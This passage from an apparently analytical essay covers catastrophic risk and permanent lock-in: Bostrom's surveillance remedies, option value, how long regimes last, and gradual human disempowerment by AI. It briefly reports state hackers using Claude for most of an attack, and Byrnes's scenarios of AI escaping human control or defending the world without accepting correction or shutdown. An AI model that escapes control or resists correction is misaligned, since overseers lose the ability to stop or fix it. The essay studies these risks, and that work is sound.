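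MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the same lack of time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into ten years, while people would still think at the same speed and elections and committee meetings would keep their usual timetables. If the progress of 1925 to 2025 had happened that fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI could also speed up defensive research and advise leaders. But many defences, such as ventilation in every school, take years to build, while an attacker needs only the design and a few copies of a weapon.

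Nielsen also doubts that defence will get enough money. Companies will pay for safety measures that make their products more attractive, but fewer will pay for protection that benefits everybody. He thinks defensive work outside the big AI companies will often earn people less money and prestige than improving AI models. He sees many useful steps towards a world that favours defence, but not a complete route to it.

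### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is far less worried. Nielsen quotes LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calling discussion of existential risk from AI "premature" and "preposterous". LeCun has also argued that if somebody with bad intentions could build a dangerous AGI, larger and better-funded groups with good intentions could build AI systems that specialised in taking it down, which he suggested calling the "AGI police".

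Computer security offers some early evidence on this, because both sides already use AI. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that repair software without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, fixed twelve flaws. The security company AISLE said its AI system had found all twelve, although experts had been checking the software for decades.

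Attackers have made progress too. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to target about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The hackers broke into a few of their targets. Some of the passwords listed in the model's output did not work. AI systems have since become considerably better at both attack and defence.

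For ordinary security, these results are encouraging for LeCun's view. Defenders can examine their own source code before they release it, and a single repair can protect millions of users. But finding 54 of 63 flaws means finding 86 per cent, and if attackers had an equally good tool that found flaws independently, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula implies that they could still use about 12 per cent of all the flaws. As WannaCry showed, a repair also protects only the people who install it. Hospitals and power stations may run old equipment for years because replacing it is expensive or requires a shutdown. Defenders can accept these failures as long as they can restore what an attacker damages.

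LeCun's comparison with the police has a similar weakness. Police prevent some murders, but they mostly investigate afterwards, and the threat of punishment deters many people. This works because a society survives each murder, but it would fail if a single undetected murderer could kill everybody.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that good AI would protect the world even if it were as capable as bad AI. One of his concerns is that responsible people would be reluctant to use AI aggressively, while an AI that had escaped human control would not be. It might also be difficult to build AI that is both safe and powerful enough to protect the world, and a less careful developer could finish first.

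The law adds to the problem. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the owners of a defensive AI system would be liable for its actions, so they could not let it break the law. The post suggests that LeCun's good AI might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one. For example, it might have to leave a dangerous program running on somebody else's computer because it had no permission to access that computer.

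There are good reasons for laws like these. In August 2003 somebody released a program called Welchia, which broke into computers to delete another harmful program, Blaster, and install the fix that would have kept it out. But Welchia created so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one of the United States Navy's. Courts can sometimes allow exceptions. In April 2021 the American authorities announced that a judge had let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking the owners. But the hacking had become public more than a month earlier, and a fast-moving attack would not leave that much time.

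Byrnes concludes that preventing a disaster might take extreme measures. Governments could forcibly stop anyone from building AGI. Developers could build friendly AI that defended the world without letting people correct it or switch it off. Or people might build a huge system of defences against every AGI after a catastrophe had changed their minds. He thinks none of these is likely. Each would need somebody with authority over the world's laboratories or computers, or a machine that nobody could overrule.

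## Whether guarding against destruction entrenches the guardians

The extreme measures that Byrnes describes raise a problem common to any threat from small groups. If a few people anywhere could destroy civilisation, the surest protection might be a government that could watch everyone and stop anyone. Such a government could also stop people from replacing it, so its control might become permanent.

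### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom (2019) reaches this problem by ruling out gentler measures. Neither secrecy nor control of materials would stop the easily made bomb he imagines, and the threat of prison does not deter people who are willing to die. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this does not help for long if destruction keeps its advantage over protection however far technology advances.

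That leaves two general remedies, preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would let a state stop any person or small group from doing something highly illegal, with extremely high reliability. Global governance would make states cooperate even where their vital security was at stake. Some threats would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

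Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and may send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of its output.

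Mistakes could be a bigger problem than money. If one person in a million were plotting mass destruction, there would be 8,000 plotters worldwide. A system that detected 99 per cent of them and wrongly suspected one innocent person in a thousand would flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly suspected only one innocent person in 10,000.

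Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to build mass surveillance and a world government, but he does not claim that the world should build them, because other reasons may outweigh it. He concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority impose its opinions on everyone. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, alternatives might never be tried.

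Waiting for a clear threat before building the system might not work either, because it would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody else might later switch on.

Something like this has happened with much simpler technology. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept unusually thorough population registers, which recorded people's religion. The officials did not compile them for persecution, but after the invasion of 1940 the Germans used the registers to help find Jews. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, though historians also give other reasons for the high death toll.

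Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Governments pass hasty laws after attacks, so this is plausible. But the careful builders would also have to keep control of the system during a panic.

### Objections from liberty and open research

Bostrom's critics doubt that a powerful guardian would make the world safer. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most dangerous inventions probably have an antidote, and that free and rapid research is the best way to find it in time. Suppose ten inventions remain to be made in random order, and one is dangerous and another is its antidote. If they appear one at a time, the dangerous one comes first half the time. If they appear five at a time, it comes first only 28 per cent of the time, because the two often arrive together.

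This assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody invents it. Ventilation systems would take just as long to build if research were faster, and Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin would have no antidote.

The essay's better argument is that a world government would want weapons and AI that nobody else had, so it might develop the very technologies it was supposed to prevent. States have also killed far more people than terrorists have, and the victims were often their own subjects. The famine caused by Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people in China around 1960, in peacetime. In the comments, the essay's author accepted that he had overstated Bostrom's position, since Bostrom never recommends the panopticon all things considered.

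In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that strict policing could create more people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of would-be destroyers, so more surveillance could produce more of them, which would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

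Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, and policing would have to provoke many more attempts to become useless. Policing that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would still reduce the number of successes unless it made attempts ten times as common. He also proposes milder measures: deradicalising people and mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. Such a map would have to be secret, though, because attackers could use it to find those technologies.

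Democracy does not remove the danger of abuse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes. Police and soldiers can still refuse orders, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that automating their work would weaken this check.

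### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill wants to avoid both destruction and the permanent rule of one set of values. In *What We Owe the Future* he recommends a morally exploratory world, with free speech, fairly free migration and many political experiments. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* welcomes this as close to what liberals have long wanted. But a country might grow strong enough to suppress all the others, so MacAskill also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market.

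Those rules would have to last. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The two kinds of lock-in are compatible because they fix different things. A constitution that guarantees elections every four years fixes how people choose a government but leaves open which one they choose.

Persson and Savulescu object that this amounts to locking in tolerance of different opinions, which also protects people who oppose tolerance. If those people gained power, they could impose the lock-in that the rules were meant to prevent.

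Some constitutions have provisions meant to deal with this. West Germany's, adopted in 1949, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that try to overthrow the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban another far-right party because that party had no realistic chance of success. A society can therefore tolerate intolerant opinions while stopping serious attempts to act on them. But judges have to decide which attempts are serious, and rulers who controlled the judges could use this power against any opposition.

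In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries, or to prevent change for centuries while people reflected, could itself dominate the world and fix its values. He thinks competition might eventually make values converge anyway, but that central regulation would make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a competition.

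This is a serious problem for any rule that only a world government could enforce, and a limit on the population of large countries seems to be such a rule. It is less serious for rules that many parties can enforce against each other, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which needed no world police force. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that MacAskill neglects the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse, and that such diversity does not require permanent war. Those institutions would be part of an answer to Hanson. But they would not stop a lone attacker with an easy bomb, because that requires every country to police its own people reliably.

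### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu want to change people rather than governments. They argue that people favour their families, their friends and the near future too much to cooperate on global problems. They propose moral enhancement to reduce this partiality, and think people may also need cognitive enhancement to better predict the effects of their actions.

It is unclear whether a safe and effective treatment exists. The hormone oxytocin was an early candidate because it seemed to increase trust. In 2011 Dutch researchers reported that it made volunteers favour their own ethnic group, which is the partiality Persson and Savulescu want to reduce. Later experiments on its social effects have had mixed results.

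Even an effective treatment to make people kinder would do little against lone attackers, because Bostrom estimates that halving their number would barely reduce the risk. If one attacker were enough to cause the destruction, the treatment would have to reach every potential attacker. It might do more against dangers that depend on a few leaders. For example, two presidents who cared more about each other's citizens would be less likely to start a nuclear war. Bostrom adds that a slightly kinder public might be more willing to support stronger institutions.

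*On the prospects of longtermism* does not say who would administer the treatment. The people who most needed it would probably refuse if it were voluntary. If it were compulsory, a government would have to find and treat everyone, which would take much the same power as Bostrom's panopticon. The government would also have to decide which motives to strengthen. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another Crooked Timber post, complains that MacAskill presumes to legislate for humanity without its consent, and says many people's consciences would reject his views on human enhancement. That complaint would apply more strongly to a compulsory programme.

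A mistaken treatment could also be harder to reverse than a mistaken law. People can resent a bad law and campaign against it, but a treatment that changed their motives might remove their wish to undo it. Lewis's Conditioners had this kind of power, and moral enhancement could create people like them even if the first doctors meant well.

### What waiting is worth

Not knowing how large a threat is gives people a reason to avoid choices they cannot undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who make an irreversible choice give up option value, which is the value of being able to use what they learn later.

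Suppose the world can appoint a guardian that nobody can ever dismiss. The guardian is worth 10 in each of two periods. The alternative is weaker safeguards, worth 7 in the first period. The danger is equally likely to be small or great, and people will know which by the second period. The weaker safeguards will then be worth 18 if the danger is small, because people will be both safe and free, and nothing if it is great.

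| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the guardian now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the weaker safeguards in both periods | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Start with the weaker safeguards, then decide | 7 | 14 | 21 |

The guardian has the higher immediate return and is also better than the weaker safeguards if people have to commit to one or the other now. But waiting is better than either, because people can keep the weaker safeguards if the danger turns out to be small (18) and appoint the guardian if it turns out to be great (10). Waiting is better only if they learn more about the danger by the second period. Otherwise, the best they could do after waiting would be to appoint the guardian anyway, for a total of 17, so they should appoint it at once.

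Waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose there is a probability *d* that an attack ends civilisation just before the second period, and that only the guardian could have prevented it. Waiting is then worth 7 + 14(1 − *d*), which is less than 20 if *d* is greater than about 7 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, that would allow a wait of about seven years. If the second period's length and values were both a thousand times as great, the limit on *d* would rise to about 29 per cent, or 33 years, because the guardian's advantage in the first period would hardly matter.

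When both acting and waiting may be irreversible, option value therefore favours whatever is most likely to leave people alive and still able to choose, and is not in itself a reason to do nothing. In the example, a guardian worth 10 that left after the first period would bring the total to 24. A temporary guardian would be better than a permanent one as long as the chance of its refusing to leave was below 29 per cent, even if a guardian that refused were worth nothing from then on.

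### Safeguards meant to stay reversible

The difficulty is making sure that the guardian gives up power. Expiry dates are the oldest method. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries the men it appointed gave up their power. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC. He eventually resigned, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire after four years, but a parliament that contained only his supporters renewed it.

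MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes how this can happen gradually. A world government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every term will certainly lose it eventually, but if that chance halves after each term, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

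MacAskill hopes that people can use the same process for good. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month and then decide, with more information, whether to continue the pause. Or a world convention might adopt a constitution that lasts only a year. One reader replied that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could itself gradually lead to lock-in. An expiry date offers more protection if renewal requires the consent of people the guardian did not appoint and cannot punish. In March 2020, for instance, American intelligence agencies lost the power they had once used to collect telephone records in bulk, because Congress did not agree on a renewal.

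Divided powers can limit a guardian during its term. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only if several independent bodies give permission, and that shows officials only what they need. Suppose there are five such bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

| Permission needed from | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action fails |
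|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 41% | Practically zero |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

A majority rule does well on both counts only if the bodies are independent. A ruler who appointed all five could get permission for anything. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) predicts that the risk of misuse would lead countries to demand a share in running any global safety system. That would make the bodies more independent, but if the countries could not agree on their shares, they might never build the system.

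Narrow monitoring gives a guardian less to abuse. Bostrom proposes that laboratories order synthetic DNA from a few closely watched suppliers instead of making it themselves. Employers could also check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous microbes. A dictator could learn almost nothing from DNA orders about who had joined a protest. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some threats, and perhaps only for a time. They would not stop an attacker who needed only glass and a battery to make a weapon.

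A guardian could also resist everything except an agreed procedure, such as a vote. The methods that might keep AI systems faithful to a ruler's wishes for millions of years could instead keep them faithful to election results. The AIs would then defend the political system against coups and attacks but stand down when voters told them to. The procedure would also need protection, because a guardian that knew everybody's secrets could blackmail candidates or mislead voters without breaking the rules.

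South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of parliament's members demand it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Members climbed fences to get in, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted against him. He agreed to lift martial law about six hours after declaring it. The vote could take place partly because many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. If the troops had been machines, the members' entry could have depended on whether those machines obeyed the constitution or only the president.

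## The conditions under which a course cannot be reversed

South Korea's parliament could end martial law because its members could still reach the chamber and enough soldiers held back. Most disasters and seizures of power leave some way to recover. Anyone who calls one irreversible has to show that every way to recover is closed and will stay closed. Recovering from destruction also requires different things from escaping control.

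### When destruction is final

People could rebuild a civilisation from four things:

- survivors who can have children
- copies of what the disaster destroyed, such as seeds, books and tools
- knowledge of how to make and run things
- resources, including soil, energy and a climate in which crops grow

Destruction is final if none of these is left. It can also be final if only some are missing, but some matter much more than others.

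If nobody survives a disaster, humanity cannot recover, whatever else remains. But a small group might survive somewhere. About a thousand people spend each winter in Antarctica, for instance, where a disease released in an airport would have trouble reaching them, although they couldn't live there for long without supplies. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from a loss of fertility while people are still alive. If a disease made everybody infertile, doctors would have several decades to find a cure or use frozen embryos.

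If humanity went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace it in this part of the universe. Based on MacAskill's guesses about other species and aliens, the chance that none ever would is at most about one in four. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests that preventing extinction might therefore be worth about 75 per cent less than it seems, if the civilisations that replaced ours were just as good.

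Copies matter most for things that nobody could invent again, such as an old variety of wheat. During the Syrian civil war, scientists lost access to a large seed bank near Aleppo. In 2015 they began withdrawing duplicates from a vault on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, which they used to start new collections in Lebanon and Morocco. To make such a loss permanent, a catastrophe would have to destroy the duplicates too, or kill everyone who knew what they were for.

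Knowledge is easier to replace, because people can rediscover it. They invented farming separately in several parts of the world, and writing at least three times. Industry is a harder case, since it arose once and then spread. Still, losing knowledge seems more likely to delay a recovery than to prevent it.

A missing resource could permanently prevent recovery, but only if it stayed missing and nobody found a substitute. Smoke from a nuclear war would clear within about a decade, while a poisoned or overheated planet might take far longer to recover than people could survive. A danger that returns whenever people rebuild, like the easily made bomb Bostrom imagines, would also prevent recovery until some generation learned to guard against it.

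### When control is final

A group's control is final if four things are true together:

- No rival exists outside its reach.
- Nobody inside can withhold work that the regime needs, or get the means to resist it.
- The regime repairs faults faster than they accumulate.
- The rulers never change their minds.

A dead civilisation stays dead without anyone's help, whereas these conditions have to hold every year for as long as the control lasts.

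A foreign state, an independent settlement in space or an alien civilisation could break the condition about rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name two further limits that no ruler could remove. Usable energy will eventually run out, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts, and some physical event might disrupt the whole universe, though standard cosmology doesn't predict one. Either would end the regime, but its subjects would die with it.

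The condition about resistance can fail if the regime still needs workers, because they can strike. In August 1980, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and workers across Poland forced the communist government to accept independent trade unions. The government banned their union, Solidarity, two years later, but more strikes in 1988 helped to bring the government back to the negotiating table, and it lost an election in 1989. Strikes wouldn't threaten a regime that had automated all its work, but people who managed to copy its AI still could.

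The regime meets the repair condition if it can repair faults faster than they appear, because the backlog then stays small. If ten faults appear each year and it can repair only nine, it will have a hundred unrepaired faults after a century. Error correction keeps up very well with random faults in stored data, but a flaw in software that every machine shares could do its damage before anyone had begun to repair it.

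A ruler's chosen successor can undo the regime despite precautions to preserve it. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles, and assured Spaniards that everything was securely settled. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in 1977.

A ruler who has second thoughts may be afraid to act on them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), found that 69 per cent of leaders in personalist dictatorships, where one man has most of the power, faced exile, prison or death after losing office. When a regime fell, 60 per cent of leaders escaped punishment if democracy followed, compared with 27 per cent if another autocracy did.

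Technology might also let rulers prevent their own second thoughts. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind. Or he could choose a preference that protects itself, such as the wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on having that wish.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the possibility that rulers who thought hard enough about philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, for example because there are moral truths for them to find. If so, only a regime that refused to consider certain questions could keep whatever values it began with. Nobody knows whether careful thinkers would agree in this way, and a regime that feared the result of such thinking could forbid it.

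### How long control could last

If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *h* is 1 per cent, the regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *h* would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Any constant hazard rate above zero brings the regime down eventually. But hazard rates can change. If the risk is *h*<sub>1</sub> in the first term, *h*<sub>2</sub> in the second and so on, the chance of surviving every term is

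(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>3</sub>) …

As long as no single risk is 100 per cent, this product stays above zero if the risks add up to a finite total, and falls to zero if they do not. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term. The risks of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on then add up to 20 per cent, and the regime's chance of ever falling cannot exceed that total. Multiplying out the formula gives a chance of about 19 per cent, so the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

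A falling risk of ending isn't always enough to make a regime permanent. In the middle row of the table, the risk in each term is 10 per cent divided by the term's number, so it is 10 per cent in the first term, 5 per cent in the second, about 3.3 per cent in the third, and so on. These risks approach zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

| Risk of falling in each term | Survive 10 terms | Survive 100 terms | Survive 1,000 terms | Survive for ever |
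|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 59% | 47% | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The halving risk is a simple model of what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a government uses each secure term to secure a longer one. He gives no probabilities, so the percentages here are only illustrations. Longer terms help the government last even if its risk of falling in each term stays the same. If that risk is 10 per cent, and terms start at ten years and double in length each time, the government has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving seventeen terms, or 1.3 million years. It is certain to fall eventually, but that would do little to help the people living under it.

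According to MacAskill, the point of no return might come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, because each step only has to make the next one possible. His hopeful example is the American constitution of 1787, which has preserved some liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States were the first country to develop superintelligent AI, and institutions based on those values then lasted indefinitely, the founders would have begun a lock-in they could not have imagined.

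But the risk may stop falling, because a government that makes coups less likely each decade can still face a small, steady risk it cannot reduce, such as an unknown flaw in all its computers. If that risk were one in a million a year, the government would have at most a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. One reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that he treats the government's motives as constant while its power grows. Each new term also gives the rulers time to quarrel or lose interest in ruling.

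### Absorbing states

MacAskill uses the example of a roulette wheel to argue that civilisation's course could become fixed even though history has always been in flux. He is responding to sceptics about long-term influence, who infer from this flux that the effects of anyone's actions should fade over time. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in a slot. In mathematical terms the slots are absorbing states, which cannot be left once entered, and a long spell of unpredictable movement is no evidence that the ball will never reach one.

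Extinction is an absorbing state for humanity, meaning one that cannot be left once entered, and permanent tyranny would be another. If the yearly chance of entering such a state stays fixed above zero, entry is eventually certain. At 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation has about a 0.005 per cent chance of avoiding such a state for ten thousand years.

If there are several absorbing states, the yearly chances of entering each determine which one a civilisation is likely to end in. A world might have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of extinction, 0.2 per cent of permanent tyranny, and 0.7 per cent of becoming a free society that is permanently safe from both. It will eventually end in one of the three, with chances of 10, 20 and 70 per cent. If people doubled their yearly chance of reaching safety, their chance of ending there would rise to 82 per cent, even if the yearly dangers stayed the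 same. Disaster is therefore certain in the end only if the danger never stops. A free society, like a tyranny, can have a chance of lasting forever if it makes each century safer than the last by a large enough factor.

By the same arithmetic, the survivors of a collapse could be likely to recover eventually even if their chance in any one year were small. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a lasting recovery and a 0.01 per cent chance of dying out, they would have a 91 per cent chance of recovering eventually, though it would take about nine centuries on average. An obstacle would make collapse permanent only if it brought the yearly chance of recovery far below the yearly chance of extinction.

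A tyranny that has a small chance of ending can do nearly as much harm as a permanent one. Suppose a free world has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling under a worldwide tyranny. If the tyranny has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending, the world spends about 9 per cent of its time under tyranny in the long run. If the yearly chance of ending is 0.01 per cent, that share rises to about 91 per cent.

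### What the lifespans of past states show

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues measured how a state's risk of ending changed with its age. They studied 324 premodern states over five millennia, using methods normally applied to human ageing, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk rose over a state's first 200 years and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years. Because the risk levelled off, a few states lasted for millennia.

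An earlier study of 42 ancient empires by Samuel Arbesman found no ageing, meaning that an empire was as likely to end at the age of 20 as at 200. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, points out in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that Arbesman left out every empire after AD 600 and some before it, so the larger study probably deserves more weight. The risk did not fall towards zero with age in either study, as it would have if states had reached escape velocity. A state whose risk levelled off at 0.5 per cent a year would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years.

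The states that did last are also poor examples of fixed control. According to a University of Exeter account of the study, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. A ruler who wanted his values to last for ever would regard that as failure.

Modern autocracies have been much shorter-lived. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They defined a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies its leaders, so a regime can outlast any one leader. Half lasted no more than 14 years, and the median for military and personalist regimes was eight. In an average year, about 2 per cent of monarchies and about 13 per cent of military regimes fell. Even a monarchy would need an annual risk of falling nearly 30,000 times lower to have a 50 per cent chance of lasting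 a million years.

More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. The median unbroken period without democracy was therefore longer than the median for a single regime, at 23 or 28 years by two common measures, compared with 14. An assessment of the risk of permanent tyranny should consider whether people would ever become free, as well as whether a particular ruler would ever fall. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders.

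These figures are strong evidence that rulers with present technology could not last for ever, but much weaker evidence about rulers with machines that reliably obey them. They measure how often regimes fell when soldiers could mutiny, leaders grew old and foreigners could invade. If technology removed those causes, the old rates would no longer apply.

A record of this length also could not show that a regime was safe for a million years. The data cover 4,587 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. Even if no regime had fallen in that time, statisticians could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 1 in 1,500. The case for permanent control therefore has to rest on an argument about causes. Scheffer doubts that modern societies are immune to whatever destabilised earlier ones.

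### One power or many

Whether control lasts also depends on how many powers there are and whether attacking is easier than defending. "Attack" here means seizing and holding territory. The comparison in this table is based on analysis rather than evidence, since nobody has ever ruled the whole world.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | The ruler has to stop every rebellion early, because a small one could win. | The ruler is secure unless rebels get a base, which they could then hold too. |
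| **Many powers** | Borders keep changing until one power wins or they destroy each other. | Each power keeps roughly what it started with. |

Easy defence usually helps the weak, but under a single world ruler it would mostly protect the ruler, because he would hold everything at the start. However, a province that armed itself in secret might be able to resist the centre for as long as the centre had resisted everyone else. The ruler would therefore need to watch for rebels, even though he had little to fear in open battle.

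If attacks were easy, a world ruler's position would be much less secure. His subjects might still not be free, since whoever overthrew him could expect to be overthrown in turn. Each new ruler would also have a strong reason to use surveillance. If the surveillance worked, the regime could last anyway.

When there are many powers, the world has the most room to change course if attack is easy, but it also runs the greatest risk of losing that ability. A series of conquests can leave a single conqueror, as happened when the Qin unified China. The Qin dynasty soon fell, but a worldwide conqueror with loyal machines might not fall so easily.

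Where many powers can easily defend themselves, none can impose a worldwide tyranny by conquest, but the distribution of power can still become permanent. MacAskill's main example is the settlement of space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, those who first own them can keep them indefinitely. If systems belonged to whoever claimed them first, most of the universe would go to whoever was strongest when settlement began, whereas an auction would give it to whoever was richest. Later owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one.

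MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft, at nearly the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The craft would carry AI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. He expects this technology to follow fairly soon after AI begins to speed up research, which is a large assumption.

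Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. MacAskill notes that earlier periods of strong defence were temporary. The land walls of Constantinople withstood sieges for a thousand years before Ottoman guns breached them in 1453. Destroying a settlement might also be far easier than seizing it. A one-kilogram object moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. If it were launched from four light years away, the defenders would have at most about five months' warning. Such threats might deter conquest, as nuclear weapons do, but they would leave every planet open to destruction.

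Settling other planets might make ownership permanent, but it would also make extinction much less likely, because a group that could ruin one planet would have little chance of ruining a million.

Several powers could also make the future irreversible by agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries might have AI systems enforce a treaty between them for ever, as long as each could verify that the other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty. They might do this to avoid a war. But if they divided the world badly, their descendants could be as powerless to change it as the subjects of a dictator.

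### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control of civilisation without anyone seizing it, a possibility that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Jedlička (2026) summarises this scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?* before criticising it. In that summary, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. Governments that run on AI no longer depend on their citizens and gradually stop serving them. Eventually people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

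The change could begin while people still appeared to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will have to compete with people assisted by AI before they compete with AI alone. If the assisted people are more efficient, they could outcompete other workers even if their work reflects people's values less well, and important work would increasingly diverge from what people want.

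Delegating decisions to AI does not in itself mean losing control permanently. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how they might lose all of these. Institutions keep moving staff and money to the latest visible crisis, and experts who could question the AI's decisions leave. Once human ability falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay, because the AI already does the work faster.

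In Sahoo's simulation, people reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These estimates deserve little trust because no society has gone through the process, so nobody can check the model against a real case. The idea of a threshold is more plausible. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons designers' tacit knowledge is lost if they die without training successors, and the skills needed to run a ministry or a power grid may be lost in the same way.

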